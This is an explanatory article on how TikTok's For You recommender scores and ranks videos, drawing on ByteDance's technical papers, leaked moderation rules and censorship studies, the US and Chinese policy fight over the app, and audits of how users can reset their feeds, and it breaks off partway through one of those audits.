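# TikTok's For You algorithm: how it works, the censorship leaks and the fight over who controls it

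## How ByteDance's recommender chooses videos

TikTok is an app for making and watching short videos. The Chinese company ByteDance built it and still runs it in most of the world, but since January 2026 a joint venture has been responsible for the American app's data, algorithm and moderation. Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance in 2012. Its first success was Toutiao, a news app launched that year that used software instead of editors to pick articles for each reader. In September 2016 ByteDance launched Douyin, a short-video app for mainland China, and a year later it launched TikTok, a separate app for users abroad with a similar interface. In November 2017 it bought Musical.ly, a Shanghai start-up with an app for lip-sync and comedy clips, for nearly $1 billion, and in August 2018 it merged that app's accounts into TikTok. TikTok was reporting a billion users by September 2021.

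Douyin and TikTok rely on a recommender, software that predicts how a user will react to each item and ranks the items accordingly. TikTok's home screen, the For You feed, is a stream of videos that the recommender picks, mostly from accounts the user does not follow, unlike the feeds of older social networks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* distinguishes three pure types of feed. In a subscription feed, users see what the accounts they follow have posted. A network feed adds whatever those accounts reshare, so a post can spread from person to person. In an algorithmic feed, users see the posts that software expects them to engage with, whoever made them. No large platform fits one type exactly, but For You comes close to the algorithmic type.

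Because the feed can draw on every public video, it doesn't run out the way a feed of friends' posts does. The political scientist Joshua Tucker calls that problem the "inventory issue" in Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm*. But creators can no longer count on their followers to see what they post. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites 2022 measurements in which an account's most viewed TikTok video had on average 64 times the views of its median video, compared with 40 times on YouTube.

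### The scoring formula

Recommenders aim at engagement, meaning actions that the app can record immediately. A company may want advertising revenue, or users who are still there next year, but neither goal helps software choose the next clip for one person. A single clip's effect on revenue, for example, is too small and too delayed to measure. Tubefilter's *In A First, TikTok Lifts Veil On Inner-Workings Of #ForYou Page Algorithm* (2020) summarized TikTok's first account, published that June, of the actions it considers: likes, shares, comments, follows and the videos a user makes. TikTok also listed captions, sounds, hashtags, language and location. This list of signals doesn't show how the recommender combines them.

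A partial answer came in December 2021, when The New York Times described an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101". TikTok's engineers in Beijing had written it for colleagues without technical training, and an employee disturbed by the sad content in users' feeds had leaked it. A TikTok spokesperson confirmed that it was genuine. The newspaper did not publish the document, and Gizmodo, which reprinted the formula from the newspaper's report, could not obtain a copy. In slightly tidied notation the formula is:

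score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Presumably, each P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this video, E(playtime) is the expected watch time, and each V is the value the company puts on the action. Gizmodo's looser description of the inputs as the number of likes and comments a video has can't explain personalization, because a raw count would be the same for every user. The recommender scores all the videos and returns those with the highest scores. The engineers warned that the equation was "highly simplified" and that the real one was much more complicated but followed the same logic.

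Here is the formula at work on two videos. Every number in the table is invented.

| | Value (V) | 12-second joke: prediction | Points | 60-second cooking lesson: prediction | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Comment | 10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Watch time (seconds) | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Play | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Score | | | 1.70 | | 2.00 |

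The cooking lesson ranks first. Suppose someone at the company then lowers only the value of a second of watch time, from 0.05 to 0.01. The joke now scores 1.30 and the lesson 1.20, so the joke ranks first, even though the predictions about this user haven't changed.

The leak omitted the real values but included their purpose. The "ultimate goal" was to add daily active users, and TikTok had chosen to optimize two measures, retention (whether a user comes back) and time spent. Sorting videos purely by score serves those aims badly, because someone who gets twenty near-identical clips in a row gets bored and leaves. Popular Science reports that the engineers therefore proposed showing more videos from a creator the user seems to like and capping the number of videos per day with the same tag. Outside audits have since tested how much each signal counts. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025),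 for example, found little change in what TikTok recommended after a user liked or shared a video.

### Douyin's own explanation

ByteDance disclosed more about its recommender in China, where it was under government pressure. In late November 2024, Chinese authorities began a three-month campaign against algorithmic abuses such as filter bubbles and discriminatory pricing. On 30 March 2025, Douyin's president, Han Shangyou, presented a website explaining the app's recommender, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025). That August, Beijing's internet regulator ordered the platforms under its supervision to publish the principles of their algorithms, and MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025) lists Douyin in the first batch.

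Douyin's "recommendation priority formula" has the same form as the leaked one, multiplying the predicted probability of an action by that action's value weight to get the video's priority, but it includes more actions. Pandaily's *Douyin's Algorithm Transparency Drive* (2025) lists likes, dislikes, follows, favorites, shares, comments, opening the comment section and watching to the end, as well as slower signs of interest, such as returning to a saved video or searching for related material later. Some actions have negative value. In its early days, when clips ran to 15 seconds, Douyin mostly optimized the share of viewers who finished a video. It moved to many objectives as longer and more varied videos arrived.

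No system can run a large model over every video for every swipe, so a retrieval step that needs less computation first finds candidates. Douyin uses a two-tower model for this step. One neural network turns the user into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each video, and the system keeps the videos whose lists are closest to the user's. A ranking model then scores those videos. Douyin's public example of a ranking model is Wide & Deep, a design that Google popularized. Its wide part memorizes which features have gone together in past data, and its deep part generalizes to rare or new combinations. In March 2026 Douyin added an interactive demonstration, which 心月 (2026) describes in *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序 平台首次发布可交互的算法科普演示* for the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Visitors can turn an "interest clock" that shifts recommendations by time of day, and drag a slider that adds randomness to make recommendations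 more varied.

Douyin insists throughout that the model finds correlations between behavior and content features "rather than understanding the content itself", according to its website, as quoted in Feng's *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*. This fairly describes how the ranking works, but it is also convenient for the company because it directs attention to the predictions and away from the value weights, which people set and none of these accounts disclose.

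ByteDance is not the only company to use this method. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a TikTok-like platform with over 400 million daily users that also combines weighted predictions of each user's actions into a personal score. A typical user goes through about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. Each swipe gives feedback on a prediction, so a short-video app has far more to learn from than a film service.

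### Monolith: keeping the predictions current

ByteDance's best-known technical paper, *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), explains how a model can learn from that feedback quickly. It describes two difficulties. Recommendation data consist largely of IDs for users, videos and much else, and new IDs arrive all the time. Users' tastes also change, sometimes within minutes, a problem that engineers call concept drift.

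A neural network can't use a bare ID number, so it looks the ID up in a table and retrieves an embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents that user or item. Training adjusts these numbers to improve predictions. With enough IDs, the table no longer fits in memory. A common remedy is hashing, which maps the IDs to a smaller range so that some of them share a row. If a football fan and a knitter share a row, every match the fan watches shifts the numbers one way, every scarf pattern the knitter watches shifts them back, and the model represents both users poorly. In practice, a small group of users and items accounts for much of the traffic, and collisions multiply as the table grows. Engineers have tolerated collisions on the assumption that IDs occur about equally often and that sharing rows does little harm.

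To measure how much collisions hurt predictions, Liu and colleagues took a public set of 25 million film ratings and hashed its IDs so that about 8% of user IDs and 3% of film IDs were lost to collisions. The model without collisions predicted better from the first pass through the data and stayed ahead. Removing collisions also improved one of ByteDance's production models, which has around 1,000 embedding tables and separate "towers" that each predict one kind of user behavior. A scoring formula needs predictions of this kind.

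Monolith avoids collisions with a cuckoo hash table, named after the bird that pushes other birds' eggs out of the nest. It consists of two tables, each with its own rule for turning an ID into a position. To store ID A, the system tries A's position in the first table. If B is already there, A takes its place and B moves to its own position in the second table, evicting any ID stored there. This continues until every ID has a place. If the moves repeat in a loop, the system rebuilds the tables with new rules. Lookup stays fast as the tables grow because each ID can be in only one of two places.

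Giving every ID its own row would still exhaust memory, so Monolith adds a row only after an ID has appeared a certain number of times. A video with only a few views provides too little data for a decent embedding anyway. A probabilistic filter further reduces the number of new IDs that get rows. Monolith also deletes rows after a period of inactivity, such as those for users who have left or videos that people no longer watch. Engineers can tune the entry threshold for each model and the expiry time for each table.

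The recommender trains on labeled examples, which pair the features behind each choice of video with the user's reaction. The system records the features when the app shows the video, but the reaction arrives later, in a separate stream and in no guaranteed order. A program called the joiner matches the two by a unique key for each request. It holds recent features in memory and moves older ones to disk because some reactions, such as purchases, take days.

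Users don't like most of the videos they are shown, and training on every non-like would overwhelm the rare likes, so the system discards some of the non-likes. This makes the predicted probability of a like too high. If users really like a video 1 time in 100 and training keeps a tenth of the non-likes, the training data contains one like for every 9.9 non-likes, and the model learns a probability of about 9%. Monolith corrects for this when it serves predictions by adjusting the log odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)); in this example it would subtract log 10. The correction is essential for a formula that adds up several predicted actions, because an inflated probability for one action would outweigh the rest.

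The last step is to send the newly learned numbers to the machines that respond to users. A model takes up several terabytes and cannot go offline while engineers replace it. But only a small fraction of users and videos are active in any given minute, so Monolith keeps a list of the embeddings that training has recently changed and sends only those, every few minutes. In the Monolith paper's example, 100,000 updated embeddings of 1,024 numbers each come to about 400 megabytes. The weights of the dense network, the part of the model that all users and videos share, change much more slowly, so Monolith updates them once a day, when traffic is low.

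#### How much the speed is worth

Liu and colleagues judge their models by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example (such as an ad that got a click) higher than a randomly chosen negative one. On their scale, 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. They used seven days of public click data from the advertising company Criteo, training on the first five days and simulating live updating over the last two.

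| Interval between updates | AUC with online training | AUC with batch training only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

More frequent updates improved results each time, but the gains shrank quickly. Going from no updates to one every five hours added 0.24 points, while going from one every hour to one every 30 minutes added 0.02. These figures alone would be weak support for updating every few minutes.

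A live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models produced a much larger effect, with online training beating batch training by 14% to 18% in AUC on each of seven days. This may well be because tastes and ads change faster in a live app than in a frozen dataset. But the paper doesn't report the starting AUC or the age of the batch model. If the batch model was old, any system that kept learning would have looked better by comparison. The test supports frequent updating but doesn't show how much it helps to update within minutes.

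Both experiments on update speed concern ads. The product that Liu and colleagues name as running on Monolith is BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance sells to other businesses. They don't say that TikTok's feed uses Monolith. But they do mention short-video ranking as a business that needs such a system, and Douyin claims that its own recommender updates within minutes, so it is reasonable to infer that TikTok's learns in a similar way.

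### Learned numbers, code and goals

*Monolith* explains how a model learns to predict, but not what ByteDance wants from the predictions. People use "the algorithm" to mean at least three different things, and disputes over TikTok often depend on which one is involved.

The learned numbers are the embeddings and the network's weights. They come from users' behavior, take up terabytes and change by the minute. Engineers write the code, which covers the design of the network, the hash table, the joiner and the retrieval step. The goals determine which actions to predict, how much each action counts and which extra rules apply, such as a cap on repeated tags. In the leaked formula, the P's are calculated using the learned numbers, and the V's are part of the goals.

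The code, the learned numbers and the value weights can each change without the others. In the worked example, lowering the value of watch time reversed the ranking without any new training. Retraining fits the learned numbers again on new data, and can leave the code and the value weights as they were. The American joint venture has promised to retrain the recommender on US data. This may change the feed a good deal, since a model trained on other people's behavior will make different predictions, but retraining alone would not change how much value the recommender gives each action. Some changes involve more than one part. If a company decides to start counting a new action, such as returning to a saved video, its engineers must collect labels for it and train the model to predict it before any weight can take effect.

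### ByteDance's ranking models since 2022

ByteDance's researchers have kept publishing and now openly name Douyin as their test bed. One line of work makes the ranking model bigger. *RankMixer* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing a model that had 16 million dense parameters with one that has 1.1 billion, about 70 times as many, while keeping the response time at 14 milliseconds. The old model's many hand-built modules used only about 4.5% of the graphics chips' theoretical capacity. RankMixer sorts more than 300 input features into a few dozen groups, exchanges information between the groups by a fixed shuffle, and gives each group its own small network. Graphics chips handle these operations well, and utilization rose to about 45%. *TokenMixer-Large* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a later paper on the same scaling problem.

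The other line of research aims to let the recommender use more of a user's history. *LONGER* (Chai, Ren and colleagues, 2025) addressed how to model long histories. Later that year, *Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (2025) presented a Douyin model that trains on histories averaging about 2,000 actions and can use up to 10,000 when recommending videos. *SequenceO1* (Guan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raised the limit to 100,000 actions, which a Douyin user can easily reach in a year.

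Comparing every candidate video with 100,000 past actions would take too much computation, so SequenceO1 first compresses the history into a summary of roughly a thousand slots. Each past action's weight is spread over the slots, so no part of the history is dropped at the start. The summary depends only on the user, so the system can compute it once and reuse it for every candidate for up to an hour. The system also compares each candidate with the latest 10,000 actions separately, without compression. In an offline test, the compressed version kept 83% of the accuracy gain of the full comparison. Much of the recent work has focused on stable tastes and habits that show only over months, whereas *Monolith* focused on a user's immediate interests.

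Both teams ran live experiments on Douyin, each comparing its method with the system in use at the time. Zhu and colleagues followed theirs for eight months, and Guan and colleagues for one month.

| Change on Douyin | Zhu and colleagues (RankMixer) | Guan and colleagues (SequenceO1) |
|---|---|---|
| Active days | +0.29% | +0.20% |
| Time in the app | +1.08% | +1.50% |
| Videos watched to the end | +1.99% | +2.33% |
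| Likes | +2.39% | +2.36% |
| Comments | +0.79% | +3.59% |
| Dislikes | not reported | −6.98% |

For someone who spends an hour a day on Douyin, RankMixer's gain in time spent comes to only about 39 seconds a day. Across hundreds of millions of users, that adds up to a large amount of attention, and each new model starts from a baseline that earlier ones have already raised. Active days are a target even in Douyin's search function, where *MSN* (2026) reports a 0.05% gain over a model based on RankMixer.

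These measures are close to those in the leaked TikTok document. Zhu and colleagues define active days as a substitute for growth in daily active users, which TikTok's engineers had called the ultimate goal. Time in the app is the leaked document's "time spent". The fall in dislikes suggests that the longer memory also meant people saw fewer videos they did not want. Neither team reports asking users whether they were glad of the extra time. RankMixer had its largest effects on the people who had used Douyin least, whose active days rose by 1.74% and time in the app by 3.64%.

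## 2019 and 2020: leaked moderation rules and China's export controls

### Pressure on ByteDance in China

A recommender can show only videos the company allows it to consider. In China the government holds ByteDance responsible for what its apps show, and it enforced this in the spring of 2018. State television criticized advertisements on Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, on 29 March. On 9 April app stores removed Toutiao for three weeks on official orders. Douyin temporarily switched off comments and livestreams for a "complete system upgrade", a phrase that The China Project's *Bytedance* calls a common euphemism for censorship. The media regulator also ordered ByteDance to shut Neihan Duanzi, a joke-sharing app with 17 million users, according to Caixin Global's *Regulator Finds Nothing to Laugh About With Joke-Sharing App* (2018).

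Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, published an apology at about four in the morning on 11 April. In China Media Project's translation, he confessed to "excessive emphasis on the role of technology" and accepted that socialist values must guide it. He promised to correct the failings of automated review, increase content review staff from 6,000 to 10,000 and distribute more material from official media. China Media Project takes the last promise as a sign that the leadership disliked algorithms that let uninterested users avoid the party's messages. A system that ranks by predicted engagement won't show official news to someone who never opens it, so ByteDance could keep that promise only by overriding the predictions.

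The letter was about ByteDance's Chinese apps and didn't mention TikTok. But the company was also writing moderation rules for users abroad, and some of them leaked the following year.

### The leaked rules

The Guardian published TikTok's internal moderation guidelines on 25 September 2019. Ten days earlier, The Washington Post had observed that the protests in Hong Kong were prominent on most social media but not on TikTok.

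Most of the rules didn't single out China. One banned criticism of the policies or social rules "of any country", according to The China Project's *TikTok censorship instructions*. Another banned distorting the history of other countries, and gave as examples the 1998 riots in Indonesia, the Cambodian genocide and Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese army crushed pro-democracy protests in 1989. A rule against stirring up separatism covered Tibet and Taiwan as well as Northern Ireland and Chechnya. A moderator could therefore hide a video about the Tiananmen massacre under what looked like a general policy against controversy. TikTok might have written such rules to avoid all political disputes or to please Beijing.

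The rule on Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, is harder to explain as general caution. It classed the movement as a "group promoting suicide". Business Insider's *Internal documents showed TikTok censoring topics that would anger China* connects this description with the Chinese government's account of a 2001 self-immolation in Tiananmen Square. The guidelines also forbade mention of 20 current and former leaders, among them Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Narendra Modi and Mahatma Gandhi. Xi Jinping was not on the list, so it left users free to mention him, though the general rule against criticizing any country's policies still applied. Commentators found his absence suspicious.

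Moderators had two main penalties. They deleted videos for a "violation" and marked others "visible to self", which meant that only the uploader could see them. Most of the political topics fell under "visible to self", but Tubefilter (2019) reports that promoting Falun Gong counted as a full violation. Engadget's *TikTok reportedly censored videos critical of the Chinese government* (2019) notes that such posts could also lead to a ban. Limiting visibility is much harder to detect than deletion, because the uploader sees only that nobody watched the video, which also happens to many dull videos. It requires no change to the recommender's predictions or value weights, because the video is never considered for anyone else's feed.

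ByteDance did not dispute that the documents were genuine. It described them as a "blunt approach" to minimizing conflict in TikTok's early days, and said it had withdrawn them in May 2019 and replaced them with guidelines that named no countries or issues. But a rule that names no country can still apply to Tiananmen Square, as the phrase "of any country" in the leaked rules had shown.

Later leaks showed that ByteDance also limited reach for reasons unrelated to Beijing. In *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*, Köver and Reuter (2019) reported for the German site Netzpolitik that moderators had to mark videos by disabled people and restrict their audience. TikTok put queer and fat people on the same list of "special users", whom it treated as likely targets of bullying regardless of what their videos contained. The rules applied until at least September 2019, and moderators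 had about half a minute to decide whether a user had, for example, autism.

In March 2020 The Intercept published TikTok's instructions for moderators to suppress videos by people they judged ugly or poor, and to block livestreams that harmed "national honor". Livestreamers also could not criticize heads of state or promote competing apps, according to Tubefilter's *TikTok Moderation Guidelines Show Users Were Punished For Political Content* (2020). TikTok said these rules either were no longer in use or had apparently never been in force.

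### Whether the suppression continued

In *TikTok vs Douyin*, written for Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, Lin (2021) partly tested ByteDance's claim that it had dropped the political rules. For seven weeks in March and April 2020, one program collected popular TikTok posts under sensitive hashtags, and another checked daily whether they were still up. Of 28,051 posts, 279 disappeared and stayed gone. At least 16 of these criticized China or showed it in a bad light, but Lin found that TikTok had left up posts similar to most of them. Users may also have deleted posts themselves. Lin concluded that TikTok did not remove posts for their hashtags alone, but that subtler censorship remained possible.

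The search tests gave a clearer result. Lin's program searched TikTok for 5,420 keyword combinations that the Chinese messaging app WeChat was known to censor, most of them about Chinese politics and Covid-19. It captured 4,685 responses, and only four were empty. Three of those were for searches concerning self-harm, and the fourth, for an insult combined with "red cross", returned normal results five months later. Douyin blocked the program after about 400 searches, but 158 of its 392 responses (40%) were restricted. Both apps contained the same code for handling restricted searches, but their servers sent different instructions, which ByteDance could change without updating the apps.

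Lin's test of posts looked for deletions, whereas the leaked rules mostly limited visibility. It also covered only the most popular posts under each hashtag, which would not have included a video that TikTok had hidden from everyone but its creator. The study is therefore good evidence against crude censorship on TikTok in 2020, but weak evidence about whether moderators limited the visibility of posts.

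#### Counting hashtags

In November 2023 TikTok defended itself against accusations of anti-Israel bias by comparing its hashtag counts with Instagram's. *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023), a report by the Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI), which works with Rutgers University, applied the same method to subjects sensitive for Beijing. Given the number of users on each platform, NCRI expected 1.5 to 2 Instagram posts for each TikTok post, and hashtags on pop culture and American politics came out near that range. The ratio was 37.7 to 1 for Tibet, 15.3 to 1 for Taiwan and 11.1 to 1 for the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority that China has detained on a large scale. For the hashtag #HongKongProtests it was 206 to 1, Newser reported. NCRI saw a "strong possibility" that TikTok promoted or demoted content according to the Chinese government's interests.

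These totals covered everything posted since each platform began. Paul Matzko of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that Instagram started in 2010 and TikTok's international version only in 2017, so posts about a topic that was popular in between would have accumulated only on Instagram. Suppose, for example, that Instagram users posted about Tibet 1,000 times a year from 2011 to 2016 and 100 times a year from 2017 to 2023, while TikTok users posted about it 50 times a year from 2017 to 2023. In the years when both apps existed, the ratio is the expected 2 to 1. The all-time totals are 6,700 and 350, or about 19 to 1, even though nobody has suppressed anything.

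Matzko also pointed out that TikTok's users are younger and may care about other things. This could help explain why NCRI found a ratio of 6.2 for pro-Israel hashtags but only about 1.3 for pro-Palestinian ones. However, part of Matzko's evidence fails because one of the two peaks of American interest in Tibet that he cites came in April 2008, before Instagram existed. Reason's *The Big Flaws in That Study Suggesting That China Manipulates TikTok Topics* repeats the objection about the platforms' ages.

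That objection can't explain the Hong Kong figure, because the largest protests took place in 2019, when TikTok was already growing fast. But TikTok was still using the leaked rules for part of that year, and it left Hong Kong in July 2020. Both could have lowered the all-time count recorded in December 2023, even if TikTok suppressed nothing in 2023. Hashtag counts also measure how many videos people posted, not how many people the recommender showed them to. NCRI's data also contained an anomaly in the other direction. It showed more than 225 million TikTok posts under #StandWithKashmir, roughly ten times the total for all the other political hashtags in the sample. NCRI thought this was unlikely to have happened without TikTok's knowledge, but automated posting or a counting error could also have produced it.

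According to openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the study had been debunked, and a member replied that it used TikTok's own method. That is a fair point against TikTok, but it means only that the company's comparison had the same weaknesses. TikTok then limited the hashtags people could look up in its advertising tool, saying users had misused it to draw inaccurate conclusions. This also made it harder to repeat the study over a shorter period, as Matzko had recommended.

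#### Searching as a teenager

NCRI's next study recorded what new users found, which avoided the problem of all-time totals. For *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs*, Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues (2025) created 24 accounts on each of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, all presented as belonging to American 16-year-olds. In July 2024 they searched for four terms and collected up to 300 videos per term on each platform, 3,435 in all. Two analysts classified each video as favorable to the Chinese Communist Party, critical of it, neutral or irrelevant, and a third settled disagreements.

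| Search term | Critical: TikTok | Critical: Instagram | Critical: YouTube | Irrelevant: TikTok | Irrelevant: Instagram | Irrelevant: YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen | 19.6% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 45.6% | 7.7% | 3.3% |
| Tibet | 5.0% | 31.7% | 12.0% | 30.9% | 4.7% | 33.0% |
| Uyghur | 10.7% | 84.0% | 19.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Xinjiang | 2.3% | 17.3% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 6.7% | 2.0% |

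TikTok returned the smallest share of critical videos for every term, but it did not consistently return more favorable ones. For Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live, 24% of its results favored the party, compared with 49% on Instagram and 53% on YouTube. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that irrelevant videos may serve to distract users from the subject. A shortage of relevant videos would produce much the same pattern, since a search engine with few matches fills its results with unrelated ones. TikTok's search for "Tiananmen" ran out after 158 videos. Searches on equally grim subjects that don't involve China would have helped separate the two explanations, but the study included none.

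Finkelstein and colleagues base their main argument for manipulation on likes. On TikTok, critical videos averaged 113,767 likes and favorable ones 28,152, yet the searches returned about three favorable videos for every critical one. They reason that critical videos should have been more common if engagement determined the results. The other platforms showed a smaller mismatch in the same direction. Dividing the favorable-to-critical ratio for videos by the same ratio for likes gives about 12 for TikTok, 4 for Instagram and 2.5 for YouTube.

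This is suggestive, but average likes per video don't show how many such videos exist. If few people post criticism of China on TikTok and a few of those posts go viral, an unbiased search would produce the same pattern. An average of more than 100,000 likes is also hard to reconcile with a blanket ban on criticism, though TikTok could be hiding only the less popular critical videos. The results also depend on how videos were classified, because scenic pictures of Tiananmen Square that didn't mention the massacre counted as favorable to the party.

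In a survey of 1,214 American adults, Finkelstein and colleagues also found that people who spent more time on TikTok had a more favorable view of China's human rights record. The correlation was 0.33, and a weaker association remained after they controlled for age, politics and use of other platforms. They acknowledged that people who already like China may spend more time on TikTok. TikTok dismissed the research as unrepresentative of real users' experience. The studies tested search with new accounts, not the For You feed, where most viewing happens, but a teenager who wants to learn about Tiananmen Square may well use search.

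The supply of videos can also change without any decision by TikTok. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) examined accounts that used the hashtag #China in February 2025 and identified 204 foreign influencers who regularly portrayed the country positively and were not known state media. Their videos would make search results more favorable to China even if the ranking were neutral.

A better test is to track individual videos, as *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) did. Every hour, it recorded the reach of 2,753 videos about three disputed topics in American politics, posted by 67 political accounts. One side seemed to reach more people, but the gap disappeared when the analysis compared accounts instead of individual videos. Videos from one account share its followers and habits, so a few successful accounts can make a whole side look favored. The audit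 found no sign of moderate or large suppression, and the same design would work for videos about Tibet or Xinjiang. There is strong evidence that TikTok had rules against such videos until 2019 and that searches in 2024 turned up less criticism of China than on rival platforms, but it does not establish that TikTok was still hiding that criticism.

### The American orders of 2020

In the autumn of 2019, before this research appeared, US senators from both parties asked for investigations into TikTok. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, began examining ByteDance's 2017 purchase of Musical.ly. Fortune (2019) reported that the concerns were censorship and the sharing of data with Beijing. That November TikTok took down a video by an American teenager, Feroza Aziz, that began as a makeup tutorial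 and turned to China's detention of Uyghurs. ByteDance blamed a "human moderation error" and restored the clip in less than an hour. The explanation came two months after the leak and did little to calm lawmakers.

On 6 August 2020, President Trump issued an order that used emergency economic powers to prohibit transactions with ByteDance after 45 days. Its stated reasons included reports that TikTok censored content on Hong Kong and the Uyghurs. A second order, on 14 August, resulted from the review of the Musical.ly purchase and gave ByteDance 90 days to sell TikTok's American business.

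The courts stopped the first order without deciding whether TikTok had censored anyone. The Commerce Department had planned to make app stores drop TikTok in September and to cut off hosting and other technical services in November. The emergency-powers law does not let a president restrict the exchange of "informational materials" or personal communications, and TikTok videos are arguably both. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app-store ban on that ground on 27 September, hours before it was to begin. Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania blocked the November restrictions on 30 October in a case brought by three TikTok creators, and Nichols also blocked them in December.

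The injunctions did not cover the order to sell. The government extended the deadline for the sale, then let it pass without enforcing it. President Biden revoked the first order in June 2021. Congress did not pass a law forcing a sale until 2024.

### China's export-control catalogue

By then a sale also depended on Beijing. On 28 August 2020, two weeks after Trump's order to sell, China's commerce and science ministries revised their catalogue of export-controlled technologies for the first time since 2008. They added 23 entries to the restricted list, which covers technologies that companies need a license to export. One entry was technology for "personalized information push services" based on data analysis. It names no company, but it describes ByteDance's recommender well. The next day the state news agency Xinhua quoted Cui Fan, a trade professor, advising ByteDance to consider suspending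 its sale talks. ByteDance promised to comply with the new rules.

Getting a license takes two stages. The exporter first applies to the commerce authorities. They review the trade side while the science authorities review the technology, normally within 30 working days. If they approve, the exporter receives a letter of intent, valid for three years. It needs this letter before it can negotiate in substance with a foreign buyer or sign a contract. The exporter then submits the signed contract to apply for the license, which takes up to 15 working days. The contract takes effect when the license is issued. The government can therefore stop a deal before serious talks begin or after the parties have agreed on terms.

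Chinese law defines technology exports broadly, to include selling patents or know-how, providing technical services and transferring technology as part of an investment. ByteDance could in principle sell TikTok's American users, brand and videos without exporting the recommender, but the buyer would have to build its own system for choosing videos, and the app would be worth much less. A sale that included the recommender would need a license from China, which the US government couldn't force it to grant even if it ordered ByteDance to sell.

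The effect of the export controls was visible within a month. In September 2020 ByteDance negotiated a deal, never completed, that would have given Oracle and Walmart stakes in a new company, TikTok Global. ByteDance said the plan would not transfer any algorithms or technology, although Oracle would be able to inspect the source code. Inspection might have revealed a rule that hid videos about Tibet, but Oracle could not have replaced the rule or changed the value weights.

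In March 2023, China's commerce ministry said that selling TikTok would involve exporting technology and would need the government's permission. The entry on personalized recommendations stayed in the catalogue through revisions in December 2023 and July 2025. ByteDance eventually licensed its recommender to the American joint venture instead of selling it. In October 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, but it is unclear whether they would change the entry.

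## 2021 to 2026: what a feed built for engagement does to users

A feed can harm its users even if nobody orders any videos hidden. TikTok's recommender gives videos points for expected watch time, but people keep watching for many reasons. One person may linger on a betting video because it is funny, and another because they are trying to give up gambling and can't look away. The recommender records the same watch time for both. The concern is that it will serve whatever holds a person's attention, including videos that harm them or that they would rather not see. Outsiders can test how strongly watching shapes the feed and whether users can correct it, but it is harder to test whether the feed makes anyone worse off.

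The Wall Street Journal brought wide attention to this concern in July 2021. It ran more than 100 automated accounts, each with assigned interests that it revealed to TikTok only by pausing on videos or rewatching them. One account lingered on anything sad. After it had seen 224 videos, 93% of what TikTok showed it was about sadness or depression. TikTok fairly objected that real people have more varied interests than a bot, but a depressed teenager on a bad night may use the app more like the bot than the average user does.

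In a test like this, called a sock-puppet audit, researchers run automated accounts and record what the feed shows them. For *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), Boeker and Urman ran pairs of accounts in the summer of 2021, with one account acting and its twin only scrolling. They needed the twins because chance plays a large part in the feed. Even when both accounts only scrolled, about two-thirds of the posts differed. Following a creator changed the feed most, and watching for longer had only slightly more effect than liking, so Boeker and Urman could not confirm the newspaper's findings. They pointed out that a user can withdraw a like or a follow but can't "unwatch" a video.

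### Getting rid of a topic

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users can undo the effect of their watch history on TikTok's recommendations. Earlier audits had mostly used TikTok's website, which lacked many of the app's features. Kaplan and colleagues ran the Android app on simulated phones and found a way to clone accounts. The app reports to TikTok's servers which videos a user has watched. The researchers recorded these reports from one account, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them again. In a check, four clones got about as many cooking videos as the original account and far more than three accounts with no history. The team could therefore start several accounts with the same history, make them behave differently, and attribute later differences in their feeds to that behavior.

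The researchers studied cooking, fitness and sports betting. They did five runs for each topic, each with three phases of 200 videos. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through its For You feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. A baseline account skipped everything. In the second phase, clones of the first account signaled a loss of interest. Some skipped every video, while others pressed "Not Interested" on each video about the topic. In the third phase, half of these accounts began watching the topic again and the other half continued as in the second phase. ChatGPT classified each video as on or off topic using its caption, hashtags and creator's profile. In a test against human raters, it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the true shares for cooking are probably somewhat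 higher.

| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic's share of the feed after seeding | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
| Topic's share in the baseline | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Runs in which "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Runs in which the topic returned after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Runs in which the topic returned after "Not Interested" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

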